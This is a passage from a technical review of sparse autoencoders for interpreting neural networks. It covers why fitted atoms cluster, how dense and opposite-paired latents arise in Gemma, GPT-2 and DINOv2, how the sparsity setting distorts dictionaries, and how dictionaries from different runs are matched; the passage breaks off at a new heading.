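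### Atoms drawn to high-variance directions

The squared-error loss weights errors equally in every direction, so a dictionary reduces it most by reconstructing the largest components of an activation accurately. In some language models, one component is much larger than the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies this in ten models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first principal component holds about 99.9% of the variance. The autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside that component. Some of their atoms, which the paper calls tiles, point largely along the first component, so they overlap with one another.

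Many atoms end up sharing a direction when each mixes a large component along it with something else. High variance alone doesn't explain the overlap, because two atoms, one for each sign, can represent any amount of that component. Suppose that, on a minority of tokens, the activation is three units of a direction u plus one unit of one of many concepts, all orthogonal to u and to one another. Separate atoms for u and the concept need coefficients of 3 and 1, which add up to 4. A single atom along the sum needs only one active latent, with a coefficient of √10 ≈ 3.16. Both an L1 penalty and a limit on L0 therefore favour the mixed atoms, and any two of these have a cosine of 0.9.

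The encoder can add to the effect because it usually scores latents by inner products, which grow with the length of the activation vector. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) describes a group of latents in a standard autoencoder for which 86% of activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors, compared with 25% expected by chance. On those tokens, most of the active latents in a BatchTopK autoencoder belonged to this group.

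The size of the problem varies widely between models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when the first component bypassed the autoencoder, the error in the remaining variance fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models tested. So in most of these models, a single dominant direction takes up little of the dictionary's capacity. One direction also seems unlikely to produce many separate clusters of atoms. The squared-error loss may matter more for how many atoms each concept gets, which depends on whether a concept can use more than one.

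### Concepts that need several dimensions

Suppose a model represents the time of year as a point on a circle of radius t, in a plane orthogonal to everything else. A dictionary of four atoms, in two antipodal pairs along perpendicular axes, can reconstruct every point exactly with at most two atoms active at a time. If only one atom may be active, the dictionary needs atoms all around the circle, each covering a short arc. With N evenly spaced atoms, the largest error is t·sin(π/N) and neighbouring atoms have a cosine similarity of cos(2π/N).

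| Atoms on the circle | Largest error, as a share of t | Cosine of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| 12 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 63 | 0.05 | 0.995 |

The 63 atoms would look like a tight cluster of near-duplicates, although the model has only one concept there.

In this setting, squared error determines how finely each concept is covered. The average squared error on a circle of radius t with N atoms is about π²t²/(3N²). If two equally frequent circles share a fixed number of atoms, the total error is smallest when N is proportional to t^(2/3), so a circle with ten times the radius gets 4.6 times as many atoms. Concepts with high variance would then have the most tightly packed atoms.

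The number of atoms grows much faster in higher dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider a concept whose values fill a sphere of radius t in d dimensions. They ask how many atoms it takes to bring every point within a distance ε of some combination of k atoms. For k < d, the answer is at least

N ≥ C(t/ε)^((d−k)/k),

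where C depends on d and k but not on ε. The proof compares areas. The combinations of any k atoms fill a k-dimensional subspace, and the part of the sphere within ε of that subspace has an area of at most a constant times (ε/t)^(d−k). N atoms give at most kNᵏ such subspaces, and their areas together must cover the sphere.

For an error of 10%, the bound is 100·C atoms for a three-dimensional concept with one active atom, and 100,000·C for a six-dimensional one. With two active atoms, the bound for the three-dimensional concept falls to about 3·C, and with k = d, d atoms reconstruct the concept exactly. The number of atoms needed grows exponentially with d only when the number allowed to be active on the concept is much smaller than d. Real dictionaries allow tens or hundreds of active atoms per token, but these are divided among all the concepts on that token.

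So the theorem leaves open whether training will use one atom or several for each value of a concept. Dalili and Mahdavi argue that the L1 penalty favours one. A vector of length t halfway between two perpendicular atoms needs coefficients that add up to 1.41t, whereas an atom pointing straight at it needs a coefficient of only t. In d dimensions the sum can reach √d·t. They prove that if the dictionary has a spare atom, an orthonormal basis of the concept's subspace does not minimise the loss.

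They describe this as the objective driving the dictionary to split, which is a stronger claim than they prove. The proof constructs a path along which the loss is constant at first and then falls, so at the start the gradient has no component along it. The argument also relies on the L1 penalty, which TopK autoencoders don't have. Yet TopK also tiled the concepts in a toy test. They placed a circle, a sphere and a helix in 64 dimensions and fitted dictionaries of 256 atoms with five standard kinds of autoencoder. All five spread each shape over tens to hundreds of atoms.

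Their alternative, the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA), replaces single atoms with small groups. It keeps the few groups with the longest coefficient vectors. This selection does not penalize using several coefficients within a group, but a separate penalty limits how many dimensions each group uses. In the toy test, a single group covered each shape.

In a standard autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small activations, Engels and colleagues found 35 atoms for days, months and years. Dalili and Mahdavi found one SASA group of six vectors that responds to all three and to seasons. Their autoencoder explained 98.8% of the variance after training on 150 million tokens, against 99.1% for a standard one trained on 300 million, so good reconstruction did not require the many separate atoms. But the group is unlikely to capture everything GPT-2 represents about time, because six vectors span at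 most six dimensions, and it takes 14 to capture 90% of the variance of these temporal concepts in the raw activations.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) names the two ways of representing such a concept. An autoencoder *captures* a manifold (a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional version of one) if one small, fixed group of atoms reconstructs every point on it, with no more atoms than the manifold's subspace has dimensions. It *tiles* the manifold if different atoms respond to different regions. Tiling can be shattering, where the regions hardly overlap, or dilution, where many partly redundant atoms are active at each point.

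The first experiment fitted TopK dictionaries of 512 atoms to artificial activations in 128 dimensions, built from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals. The manifolds shattered when very few atoms were active. Capture was best at about four active atoms, and dilution gradually set in above that. A dictionary can thus tile because its sparsity limit is either too strict or too loose.

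For a real model, they trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, with 64 to 256 active atoms. For each known manifold, they added atoms one by one, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of atoms passed the dimension of the manifold's subspace, which they classify as dilution. On the manifold for years, some latents responded to the year's last digit and fired every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

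When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations step by step from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's answer probabilities changed smoothly. This is good evidence that the model uses the region between the two points, so the manifolds are not just a by-product of plotting. If the two days were represented by unrelated directions, we would not expect the model to use that region.

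One of their results seems to be evidence against tiling as a cause of coherence. They took three atoms each for colours, days and temperature, and found that patterns of joint activity revealed which atoms belonged together, while cosines between atoms did not. They fitted an Ising model, which gives each pair of latents a positive coupling if the two fire together more often than their separate rates and their links to other latents would predict, and a negative coupling if they fire together less often. Couplings should be positive for captured manifolds and negative for shattered ones.

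But three atoms per concept are too few to test for tight clusters. Three atoms that tile a circle evenly are 120 degrees apart, so their pairwise cosines are −1/2. High cosines appear only between neighbours on a finely tiled manifold, and the three most useful atoms will tend not to be neighbours, because neighbours explain much the same variance.

### Nested concepts

A dictionary can also learn similar atoms for concepts that are simple, orthogonal directions if one concept occurs only when another does. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows this for the standard loss with an L1 penalty, non-negative codes and unit-length atoms. The analysis assumes the best possible code for each activation, so it separates the effect of the loss from that of the encoder.

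Take a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent, with a cosine of c between their atoms, and suppose that the labrador latent fires only when the dog latent does. A small change then always lowers the loss:

1. Tilt the labrador atom towards the dog atom by adding ε times the dog atom to it.
2. Reduce the dog coefficient by ε times the labrador coefficient, so that the reconstruction stays the same. For small ε the dog coefficient remains positive, because the dog latent is on whenever the labrador latent is.
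3. Scale the tilted atom back to unit length. Its length has grown by a factor of about 1 + εc, so the labrador coefficient has to grow by the same factor.

If z is the labrador coefficient, the sum of the coefficients changes by −εz + εcz = −ε(1 − c)z, which is negative unless the atoms are identical. The original pair was therefore not optimal, and no optimal dictionary contains a latent that fires only while another latent with a different atom is active.

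Exceptions can rescue the pair. Let M be the largest labrador coefficient on any token where the dog latent is off. Step 2 would make the dog coefficient negative there. To prevent this, one can raise the dog coefficient by εM on every token and let the offset b cancel the effect on the reconstruction. The change then pays off only if the average saving exceeds that cost, so the pair can be optimal only if

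M ≥ (1 − c)z̄,

where z̄ is the labrador coefficient averaged over all tokens, including those where it is zero. For a rare latent this is easy to satisfy. If it fires on 1% of tokens with a coefficient of about 5, then z̄ = 0.05, and a single token with a coefficient of 0.1 is always enough.

Dorrell's full condition covers all latents at once. It uses each latent's coefficient divided by its average, uⱼ = zⱼ/z̄ⱼ. For every latent i, the list of values 1 − cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) must be a weighted average of the lists u on tokens where latent i is off, which means it must lie in their convex hull. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum.

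Suppose "dog" is the direction (1, 0, 0), and the labrador-specific and poodle-specific parts are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A labrador is then (1, 1, 0). Representing it with separate atoms takes two latents whose coefficients add up to 2, while a single atom along (1, 1, 0) takes one latent with a coefficient of 1.41. The combined atoms for labradors and poodles have a cosine of 1/2 with each other and 0.71 with the dog atom, although the three underlying directions are orthogonal. If the shared "dog" part is three times as strong as the breed-specific part, the atoms for any two breeds have a cosine of 0.9.

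This leads to two effects researchers had already observed. In *feature splitting*, several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace a broad latent from a smaller one. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into latents for digits, letters and encoded ordinary text. In *feature absorption*, the broad latent remains but doesn't fire on some inputs it should cover. Chanin and colleagues found in 2024 that a latent for words starting with S can fail to fire on "short" because a latent for that word fires instead. With absorption, the dog latent in the example would mean "a dog of some breed without its own atom". Both effects remove the nesting, since the remaining latents no longer fire together.

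The rate of absorption depends on the autoencoder. Dalili and Mahdavi trained several kinds, including their own grouped version, on GPT-2 activations and measured absorption with Chanin and colleagues' first-letter test. The average rate was 5% for the grouped version, 11% for TopK, 27% for ReLU and 55% for JumpReLU. The activations were the same each time, so these differences must come from the fitting.

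The pressure to split persists as dictionaries grow. Whenever two different atoms are active on an activation, a new atom along their weighted sum reconstructs it equally well with a smaller total coefficient, by the triangle inequality. Dorrell shows that, with enough atoms, some optimal dictionary uses at most one atom for each activation. Activations on the same ray from the offset b can share an atom, and those very close to b need none. (When activations vary along a single line, at most two atoms are needed, which is relevant to dense latents.) So a "maths" latent splitting into "geometry" and "topology" in a larger dictionary doesn't establish that the model stores the two separately.

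Dalili and Mahdavi argue that splitting stops once every direction in a concept's subspace is within an angle of about λ/t of some atom. But further splitting would still bring small gains because, by the argument about sums, a new atom lowers the loss for any activation that uses two atoms. In practice, the number of atoms will usually set the limit, since a dictionary has far fewer atoms than there are activations.

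### The condition tested on GPT-2

Dorrell checked the condition on a standard autoencoder with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small using OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. On about 65,000 OpenWebText tokens, Dorrell found no violations among the 14 million pairs of sufficiently active latents or among the larger sets tested, which had up to 100 latents.

To see whether the test could fail, Dorrell applied the same autoencoder to activations it was not trained on. On OpenWebText tokens, 22 pairs violated the condition at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4, but none did at layers 7 and 9. At layer 8, English Wikipedia produced no violations, but French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and computer code all produced some. In one case from Python code, a latent that responds to stray spaces in ordinary prose fired on indentation, and a latent that responds to islands and beaches in prose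 fired only within that indentation.

These results agree with the theory, but the test is lenient. A pair can pass if the narrow latent fires alone on just one token. Most of the failures came from a latent that began to fire on nearly every token, which makes any latent that fires alongside it look nested. A pass on the training data could mean either that the loss has removed nested latents or that GPT-2 had no nested concepts at that layer. We can't use the condition to tell which, because it is computed only from the fitted codes.

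### What would tell the explanations apart?

The explanations predict different patterns within a cluster of similar atoms.

| Source of overlap | Cosines within the cluster | Effect of a larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated concepts in the model | Higher for concepts that share contexts | Cluster stops growing once each concept has an atom |
| One dominant direction | All atoms share that direction, whatever their topic | More atoms may mix it with other concepts |
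| Tiling of a manifold | High for neighbours, low or negative for distant atoms | Cosines of neighbours approach 1 |
| Nested concepts | Roughly equal for all narrow concepts of one kind | More and narrower atoms |

Dominant directions and nested concepts produce similar geometry because both give atoms a shared component. Removing the dominant direction from the activations and retraining can distinguish the two causes. Overlap due to that direction should disappear, while atoms for nested concepts such as dog breeds should stay as similar as before.

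How often similar atoms fire together is further evidence about why they are similar. They should often be active in the same contexts if they stand for correlated concepts, but should mostly replace one another if they tile a manifold finely or stand for alternatives such as dog breeds. In Fel and colleagues' DINOv2 dictionary, atoms that fired together were only slightly more similar than others. Correlated concepts are therefore unlikely to explain most of the overlap in that dictionary, but this result doesn't rule them out, because sparse codes discourage two similar atoms from firing on the same token even when both concepts are present.

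Circles are a hard case because they can form for two reasons. In the bag-of-words network of Prieto and colleagues, months form a circle because of how they co-occur. But they also trained networks to add numbers modulo 113 and to judge the relative position of American cities, using each pair of inputs only once so that no two inputs were correlated. The first network still arranged the numbers in circles, and the second arranged the cities as a map. Prieto and colleagues call these value-coding features because they encode a quantity the task requires, such as a coordinate. Keeping only the directions for these quantities reduced accuracy slightly, to 94% for addition and 93% for the map, while removing those directions reduced it to 3% and 22%.

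One suggested test is to compare the geometry with co-occurrence in the data. If the two don't match, the model probably uses the circle for a computation. For months in a real language model they do match, but the model may also need the order of the months to reason about dates. A cleaner test would be to train a model on text in which months co-occur at random but the task still depends on their order.

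## What are always-active and other dense concepts?

Some latents are active on a large share of all tokens. These dense codes depart from the sparse-coding picture, as similar atoms do. In 2024, Gao and colleagues examined the densest latents in a range of autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small and repeatedly found the same ones. One was active on about 40% of tokens and grew stronger later in the text. Another, active on about 35%, was stronger near the beginning. A third responded to the first token (30%) and a fourth to repetitive text such as series of dates (20%). Among the ten densest latents, they often found two whose atoms had a cosine close to −1, and the less dense of the two always seemed uninterpretable. They guessed that the optimiser had failed and that one latent cancelled spurious activity in the other.

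Later work instead supports the view that many dense latents track something the model represents on most tokens, and that the opposite pairs arise because the codes can't be negative.

### Removing the dense subspace

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied the latents that are active on 10–50% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B. To test whether training creates these latents, they fitted a TopK autoencoder to layer 25, the model's last, and removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from every activation. A new autoencoder trained on what was left learned almost no dense latents. As a control, they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, and the new autoencoder still learned many dense ones. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents settled within about 100,000 steps,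 and longer training didn't remove them.

No new dense latents appeared in the remaining space, as they should have if training produced them from any data. This shows that density depends on particular directions in Gemma's activations, but not that each of those directions represents a dense concept. Many rare concepts could share a few directions, and a latent that responds to all of those concepts would be dense. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of their latents are such mixtures. The control also matched only the number of latents, so the two removals may have taken away very different amounts of variance.

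The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that autoencoders trained from different random initializations learn the same dense subspace but different individual dense latents. The subspace is therefore better evidence about the foundation model than any single latent is.

### Opposite pairs

Sun and colleagues measure how close a latent is to having an exact opposite with an antipodality score,

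sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ),

where wᵢ is the latent's row of encoder weights and dᵢ its atom. The score is close to 1 if some other latent has nearly opposite encoder weights and a nearly opposite atom. Two near-duplicates would score just as high, but they found none. Since neither cosine can exceed 1 in size, a score above 0.9 means that both are beyond 0.9.

Most latents with a density above 30% scored over 0.9, and the score rose with density. The pattern also held in GPT-2 small, an earlier layer of Gemma, and both TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders. According to the workshop paper, the two latents in a pair are never active on the same token.

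### What the dense latents respond to

Sun and colleagues then took the dense latents at every layer from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders, and sorted them into six classes.

| Class | Test for membership | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation beyond ±0.4 with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | Sentence and paragraph position before layer 10, position in the text at all depths |
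| Context-binding | Steering shifts the topic the intended way in over 75% of the cases where it shifts | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Over 20% of the encoder weights' length lies in the ten directions with the least effect on next-token scores | Last layers |
| Alphabet | At least 90% of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, begin with the same character | Dense only in the last layer |
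| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs predict its activity with a score (AUC) above 0.75 | Early layers |
| Principal-component | Cosine above 0.75 with the first principal component | Usually one opposite pair |

Position and word type are dense by nature, because every token has a place in its sentence and a large share of the words in any text are nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. The position latents seem to follow real structure, since adding line breaks in the middle of a paragraph did not affect the latents for paragraph position. But the cut-offs are lenient. A rank correlation of 0.4 means position accounts for only 16% of the variance in the ranks. Many early latents reach an AUC of about 0.8 for meaningful words, which a latent would get by firing on 80% of those words and 20% of the others.

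Alphabet latents concern the first letter of the next token, not the current one. At layer 25, 114 latents pass the test, but only 21 of them are dense. Those 21 make up 20% of the layer's dense latents, which implies about 105 dense latents in all, or 0.6% of the dictionary. Each dense latent is active on at least 10% of tokens, so an average token activates at least 10 of them.

The principal-component latents are harder to interpret. One pair of opposite latents reconstructs most of the first principal component, and the other dense latents are only weakly related to the top five components.

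### Steering and entropy

Some dense latents in the middle layers stay active over long stretches of text, and their opposites often become active instead when the topic changes. These latents respond to different things in different documents. A pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a direction works like a register that marks which idea in the current text is active.

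They tested this by steering. Gemma continued passages of at least 400 tokens three times each, once without steering and once steered towards each latent of a pair. To steer, they removed the pair's subspace from the activation and then added the chosen direction at twice its strength from earlier in the passage. A second language model classified each continuation by which latent's activating phrases, taken from the same passage, it resembled. Among the best pairs, when steering changed this classification, the change was in the intended direction 81.5% of the time for one pair at layer 13 and 76.5% for one at layer 12. Steering unrelated to the topic should be right about half the time.

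The judge found 2–5% of continuations unclear when it used phrases from the same passage and 53–80% when it used phrases from other passages. This comparison is weaker evidence for a register, because a continuation about casinos will resemble neither of two sets of phrases about hospitals, whatever the latents encode. Sun and colleagues concede that the directions could instead represent some general property that is difficult to name.

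The nullspace latents have the clearest function. Gemma's unembedding matrix turns the final activation into a score for every possible next token. Some directions barely affect these scores, although they account for a substantial part of the activation's length. At layer 25, only 0.4% of latents pass the nullspace test, but three-quarters of those are dense, making up 40% of the layer's dense latents.

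A direction that the unembedding maps to roughly zero can still change how confident the prediction is. Before computing the scores, Gemma divides the activation by its root mean square, a step called RMSNorm. A large component in such a direction increases the divisor, which shrinks all the other components and brings the scores closer together. This spreads the prediction over more tokens, raising its entropy. If the model uses a direction in this way, removing the component should lower the entropy, but by much less if the divisor is held at its original value.

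Sun and colleagues found this effect when they replaced the component along each nullspace atom with a constant. For some atoms, the entropy of the model's output changed far more than it did for 50 randomly chosen latents. Removing the most influential pair lowered the entropy, and freezing the divisor removed much of the effect. The pair's activity also correlated strongly with the entropy. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy and may carry some other signal, such as the one that lets attention go to a token whose information isn't needed.

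Fewer than half of the dense latents fit any class. Layer 25 is better covered than most layers, since the nullspace and alphabet classes alone could account for up to 60% of its dense latents. The classification also uses only one model and one autoencoder per layer. Some latents may be hard to explain because they mix several dense variables. Variables that are nearly always present together can be recombined without worsening reconstruction, so training does little to separate them. For example, latents that track sentence position often track paragraph position too.

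### Position in DINOv2

The dense concepts found in the vision model DINOv2 are simpler. Fel and colleagues compared how often each of their 32,000 DINOv2 atoms fires with its average strength when it fires. Atoms that fire often are usually weaker, and three outliers fired across the entire data set at low strength. They encode whether a patch lies on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image.

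Linear readouts can recover a patch's exact position up to layer 8. In the final layers, the position information shrinks to a plane, which is enough for one horizontal and one vertical coordinate. Since every patch has a position, a faithful code for position can't be active on only a few patches.

How much of the code the three atoms take up depends on how often each one fires. If all three fire on every token, they use three of the eight places available on average. If either "left" or "right" fires on each token, but never both, and "bottom" fires only in the lower half of the image, they use about one and a half on average.

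### One variable, two latents

A horizontal coordinate has two atoms even though it is a single variable. Dorrell explains why by solving the case of one number x that varies across tokens, with unit-length atoms, non-negative codes, an L1 penalty and a free offset b.

In one dimension, an atom can only be +1 or −1. Latents that point the same way can be merged without changing the reconstruction or the penalty, so two latents are always enough, even if x has a cluster of extreme values that seems to deserve its own. When the penalty is small, the reconstruction is almost exact and the codes are

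z₊ = max(x − b, 0), z₋ = max(b − x, 0).

On each token, the two coefficients add up to |x − b|. The best offset b therefore minimises the average of |x − b| and is the median of x.

Now suppose x is at its minimum on a share q of tokens, and b starts at this minimum, so only z₊ is active. Raising b by a small amount ε lowers z₊ by ε on a share 1 − q of tokens but raises z₋ from 0 to ε on the rest. The total activation falls if q is less than 1/2. So one latent is best if x is at its minimum on more than half of tokens, and otherwise the best code has two opposite latents that split at the median.

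For five tokens with values 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, the median is 0 and one latent is enough to represent them all. For 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3, the median is 1. One latent fires on the 2 and the 3, the other fires on the two zeros, and their coefficients add up to 5. With a single latent and b = 0, the coefficients would add up to 6.

Neither latent in a pair can be active on more than half of the tokens. A larger penalty lowers the densities further because values close to b are then coded as zero. The densities of 10–50% in Gemma are consistent with this. In Dorrell's simulation with ten latents, only two ended up active, and they had the predicted values.

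The dense variable therefore comes from the data, and it is represented by a pair of latents because the coding is non-negative. As a result, a latent's density can be quite different from that of the underlying concept. A component that has the same value on every token is absorbed into the offset and gets no latent. If a concept is either present or absent, and is present on 80% of tokens, the median value is "present", so the optimal latent fires on the 20% of tokens where the concept is absent.

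Dorrell's argument depends on the L1 penalty, but Sun and colleagues used TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders. A fixed penalty for each active latent produces a similar split for a different reason. The best place for b is then where the values of x are most concentrated, because tokens close to b need no active latent. If that point is inside the range of x, some values lie on each side of it, so representing x again takes two opposite latents.

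With two dense variables, the choice of axes can be arbitrary. If the activations spread evenly in all directions of a plane, any two perpendicular axes, each with an opposite pair of atoms, give the same average penalty. Runs with different random starts could then learn different axes in the same plane, which may be why the dense subspace is stable across runs while its latents are not.

### What signed codes do to the pairs

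If coefficients can be negative, one latent can represent both directions along the line. Dorrell reports that the opposite pairs disappear under the signed AbsTopK rule, and credits the observation to Sun and colleagues. The variable is as dense as before, but its density is easier to see in a single latent. The two latents of a pair are never active together, so their densities add when they merge. For example, latents active on 40% and 35% of tokens would become one latent active on 75%.

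Merging two opposite latents into one signed latent isn't always right, though. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, two unrelated features can point in opposite directions simply because they rarely occur together, so a signed latent would have two unrelated meanings. The pair's combined density helps to distinguish this case from two halves of a dense variable, since two rare features are both absent on most tokens, while a dense variable keeps one latent or the other active much of the time. In Gemma, the densest latents have the highest antipodality scores, so most of their pairs are probably halves of one variable. Rare opposite latents would need to be checked to see whether their meanings belong together, as male and female do in Zhu and colleagues' example.

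### How the sparsity setting changes density

The densities of all latents add up to the average L0, which the researcher chooses. One of Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries had 2,048 latents with 512 active at a time. Its average density was 25%, so a typical latent counted as dense regardless of what GPT-2 represents. With 131,072 latents and 32 active, the average is 0.024%.

Large values of k can also change the kind of solution training finds. An autoencoder could learn the k directions that explain the most variance and use all of them on every token, much like principal component analysis. This solution becomes competitive as k approaches the number of dimensions, which is 768 in GPT-2 small. To detect such solutions, Gao and colleagues averaged the densities of the 768 densest latents. Dense solutions began to appear around k = 256 and were pronounced at k = 512. Their latents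 were noticeably less interpretable, and switching one off affected more than just a few next-token predictions. Yet they did well on an automatic test that describes each latent by the word patterns that activate it, because a latent that fires almost everywhere is trivial to describe.

Setting L0 too low does more damage. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) uses artificial activations built from 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions. Each feature was present on between 5% and 34.5% of data points, and 41 of them were dense by the 10% threshold. Some tended to occur together. Data points contained 11 features on average, and with L0 set to 11, a BatchTopK autoencoder recovered all 50. This shows that density alone doesn't prevent recovery, at least when the features are orthogonal.

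With L0 set to 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for the most frequent features were affected most. The squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features under the same limit, so minimizing the error favored the wrong atoms. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is below its true value, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum. With L0 set to 18, the autoencoder also mixed features but learned many correct latents.

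In a smaller test, one feature was positively correlated with four others, and data points contained two features on average. The autoencoder started from the correct atoms with L0 set to 1.8, and training added some of the shared feature to each of the other four atoms. When the correlation was negative, training subtracted it instead. A dense concept can therefore be spread across the atoms of the features it is correlated with, which makes those atoms more similar.

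Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore use the average absolute cosine between atoms as a guide to the right L0. In their artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen this way coincided with the best performance on tests of how well single latents detect known concepts. They conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have too low an L0. However, using this guide means assuming that the model's own features are nearly orthogonal. If related concepts overlap, the L0 with the lowest cosines may not be the correct one.

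Density at a single setting is therefore weak evidence about the model, and latents that stay dense across settings are better evidence. Gao and colleagues' position latents appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, and Gemma's principal-component pair persisted across changes to both L0 and dictionary size. Sun and colleagues classified the other dense latents at only one setting per layer.

### Can a small dense part rescue the hypothesis?

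Dense latents can satisfy the sparsity condition of the LRH, and signed coefficients remove the opposite pairs that violate quasi-orthogonality. But dense latents violate the assumption behind superposition that each concept is rare. In the example by Shi and colleagues, two features share one dimension. If each feature is present 30% of the time, the ReLU readings recover only 57% of its variance, and if each is present one-third of the time, they do no better than a linear reading. A dense concept therefore needs a direction almost entirely to itself.

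An obvious repair is to give such concepts their own term:

x ≈ b + Uy + Dz.

U has a small number r of orthonormal columns, and the entries of y can take any value on any token. Dz is the sparse part, and the atoms in D are nearly orthogonal to the columns of U. Fel and colleagues interpret their results this way, as a few universal features alongside many selective ones.

The dense part could be small. Position in the last layers of DINOv2 needs only r = 2. The roughly 105 dense latents at Gemma's layer 25 span at most 105 of 2,304 dimensions, or less than 5%, and fewer if most come in pairs. The retraining experiment also supports the repair, since retraining on the activations left after the removal produced almost no dense latents.

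But the repair loses part of the appeal of sparse coding, because sparsity singles out particular directions and y isn't sparse. Rotating U and changing y to match leaves Uy unchanged, so the data determine only a subspace. Identifying meaningful directions within it requires further evidence, such as the entropy test.

The border between the two parts is also unclear in language models. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithms of latent densities in GPT-2 small roughly follow a bell curve, with no separate group of dense latents. In Gemma, a latent for tokens that begin with R is active on 16% of tokens and one for tokens that begin with BR on 0.6%, although both detect how a token begins. The value of r therefore depends on an arbitrary cut-off, and a model with a large enough r can fit any activations. In DINOv2, the three position atoms are much easier to distinguish from the rest.

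Some of the evidence fits neither part. If the context-binding latents are registers, their directions have no fixed meaning, so they are neither sparse nor dense concepts in the sense of the linear representation hypothesis. And in DINOv2, the patch activations of a single image still lie on a smooth, low-dimensional set after position has been removed, so the sparse-coding model leaves out other structure besides position.

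### Variation spread over many directions

A dense variable with one dimension is cheap for a sparse code, because it takes one active latent per token. Dense variation in many dimensions is expensive, and the sparsity rule tends to discard it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, show this for activations of the form

x = a·v + s·g.

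Here v is a fixed direction, and g is random Gaussian variation with an average squared length of 1, spread evenly over N other directions. The dictionary is ideal, with one orthogonal atom for each direction, and coefficients can have either sign, so any loss must come from the sparsity rule.

An L1 penalty with weight λ moves each coefficient towards zero by λ/2 and sets any coefficient smaller than λ/2 to zero. If a = s = 1 and λ = 0.2, the fixed direction keeps a coefficient of 0.9. With N = 100, a typical coefficient in the spread-out part is 0.1, equal to the threshold, and the code retains 15% of that part's squared length. With N = 900, a typical coefficient is 0.033 and the code retains 0.04%. Ma and colleagues prove that the retained share shrinks exponentially with N.

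A hard limit on the number of coefficients has a similar effect. If the code keeps only the K largest, it captures on average at most a fraction K(2 ln(2N) + 2)/N of the spread-out part. For K = 8 and N = 1,000, this bound is 14%.

A larger dictionary does little to improve the reconstruction of Gaussian noise. When Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise with 32 active latents, the error scaled as the number of latents to the power −0.04. On GPT-2 activations, the exponent was about −0.26. Doubling the dictionary thus reduces the error by about 3% for noise and 16% for GPT-2. Dense variation spread over many dimensions, like this noise, ends up mostly in the reconstruction error, so a count of dense latents covers only the dense structure that needs few dimensions.

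Ma and colleagues developed the theory because they doubted claims that certain latents represent reasoning. These latents might detect a stable cue, such as the word "wait", while the sparse code drops the more varied activity that accompanies it. They tested latents that fire more on reasoning than on other text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and data set. When they inserted a few associated tokens into text without reasoning, between 45% and 90% of these latents became active. This would be expected if the latents detect cues, but the test can't show whether the discarded part of the activations contained a signal for reasoning.

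## Do fitted atoms match known atoms, or each other across runs?

A fitted dictionary is informative about a foundation model only if its atoms depend more on the activations than on random choices made in training. Researchers check this in two ways. They can build artificial activations from known atoms, called planted atoms, and test whether an autoencoder recovers them. Or they can fit dictionaries to a real model's activations several times, each with a different random seed, and test whether the atoms match across runs. Only the first method has correct atoms to compare with, and it works only on artificial data.

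*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) applies both tests to six kinds of autoencoder and to a new method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), which searches for each code separately during training. ConSDL did best on nearly every measure. The results also show when agreement between runs is good evidence that the fitted atoms match the known ones, and when it is misleading.

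### How to match two dictionaries

Training returns atoms in an arbitrary order, so we have to pair them before comparing them. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. Taking the closest pair first can give a lower total. Suppose one run has atoms at 25° and 70° in a plane, and another has atoms at 0° and 45°. The closest pair is 25° and 45°, with a cosine of 0.94, but this leaves 70° to pair with 0°, with a cosine of only 0.34. The Hungarian algorithm pairs 25° with 0° and 70° with 45°, each with a cosine of 0.91.

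Choi and colleagues then compute two scores. If π(j) is the partner of atom j,

decoder-cosine score = average over j of cos(dⱼ, d′_π(j)),
coefficient-correlation score = average over j of corr(zⱼ, z′_π(j)),

where corr is the Pearson correlation between the two latents' coefficients over many activations. Correlation ignores scale, so a method that makes all coefficients too small by the same factor loses nothing. Both scores measure *recovery* when one of the dictionaries is the planted one and *agreement* when both come from training.

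Unrelated dictionaries have a decoder-cosine score above zero, because each atom has thousands of candidates to match. The score is about 0.14 for two sets of 12,288 random atoms in 768 dimensions.

### Searching for codes during training

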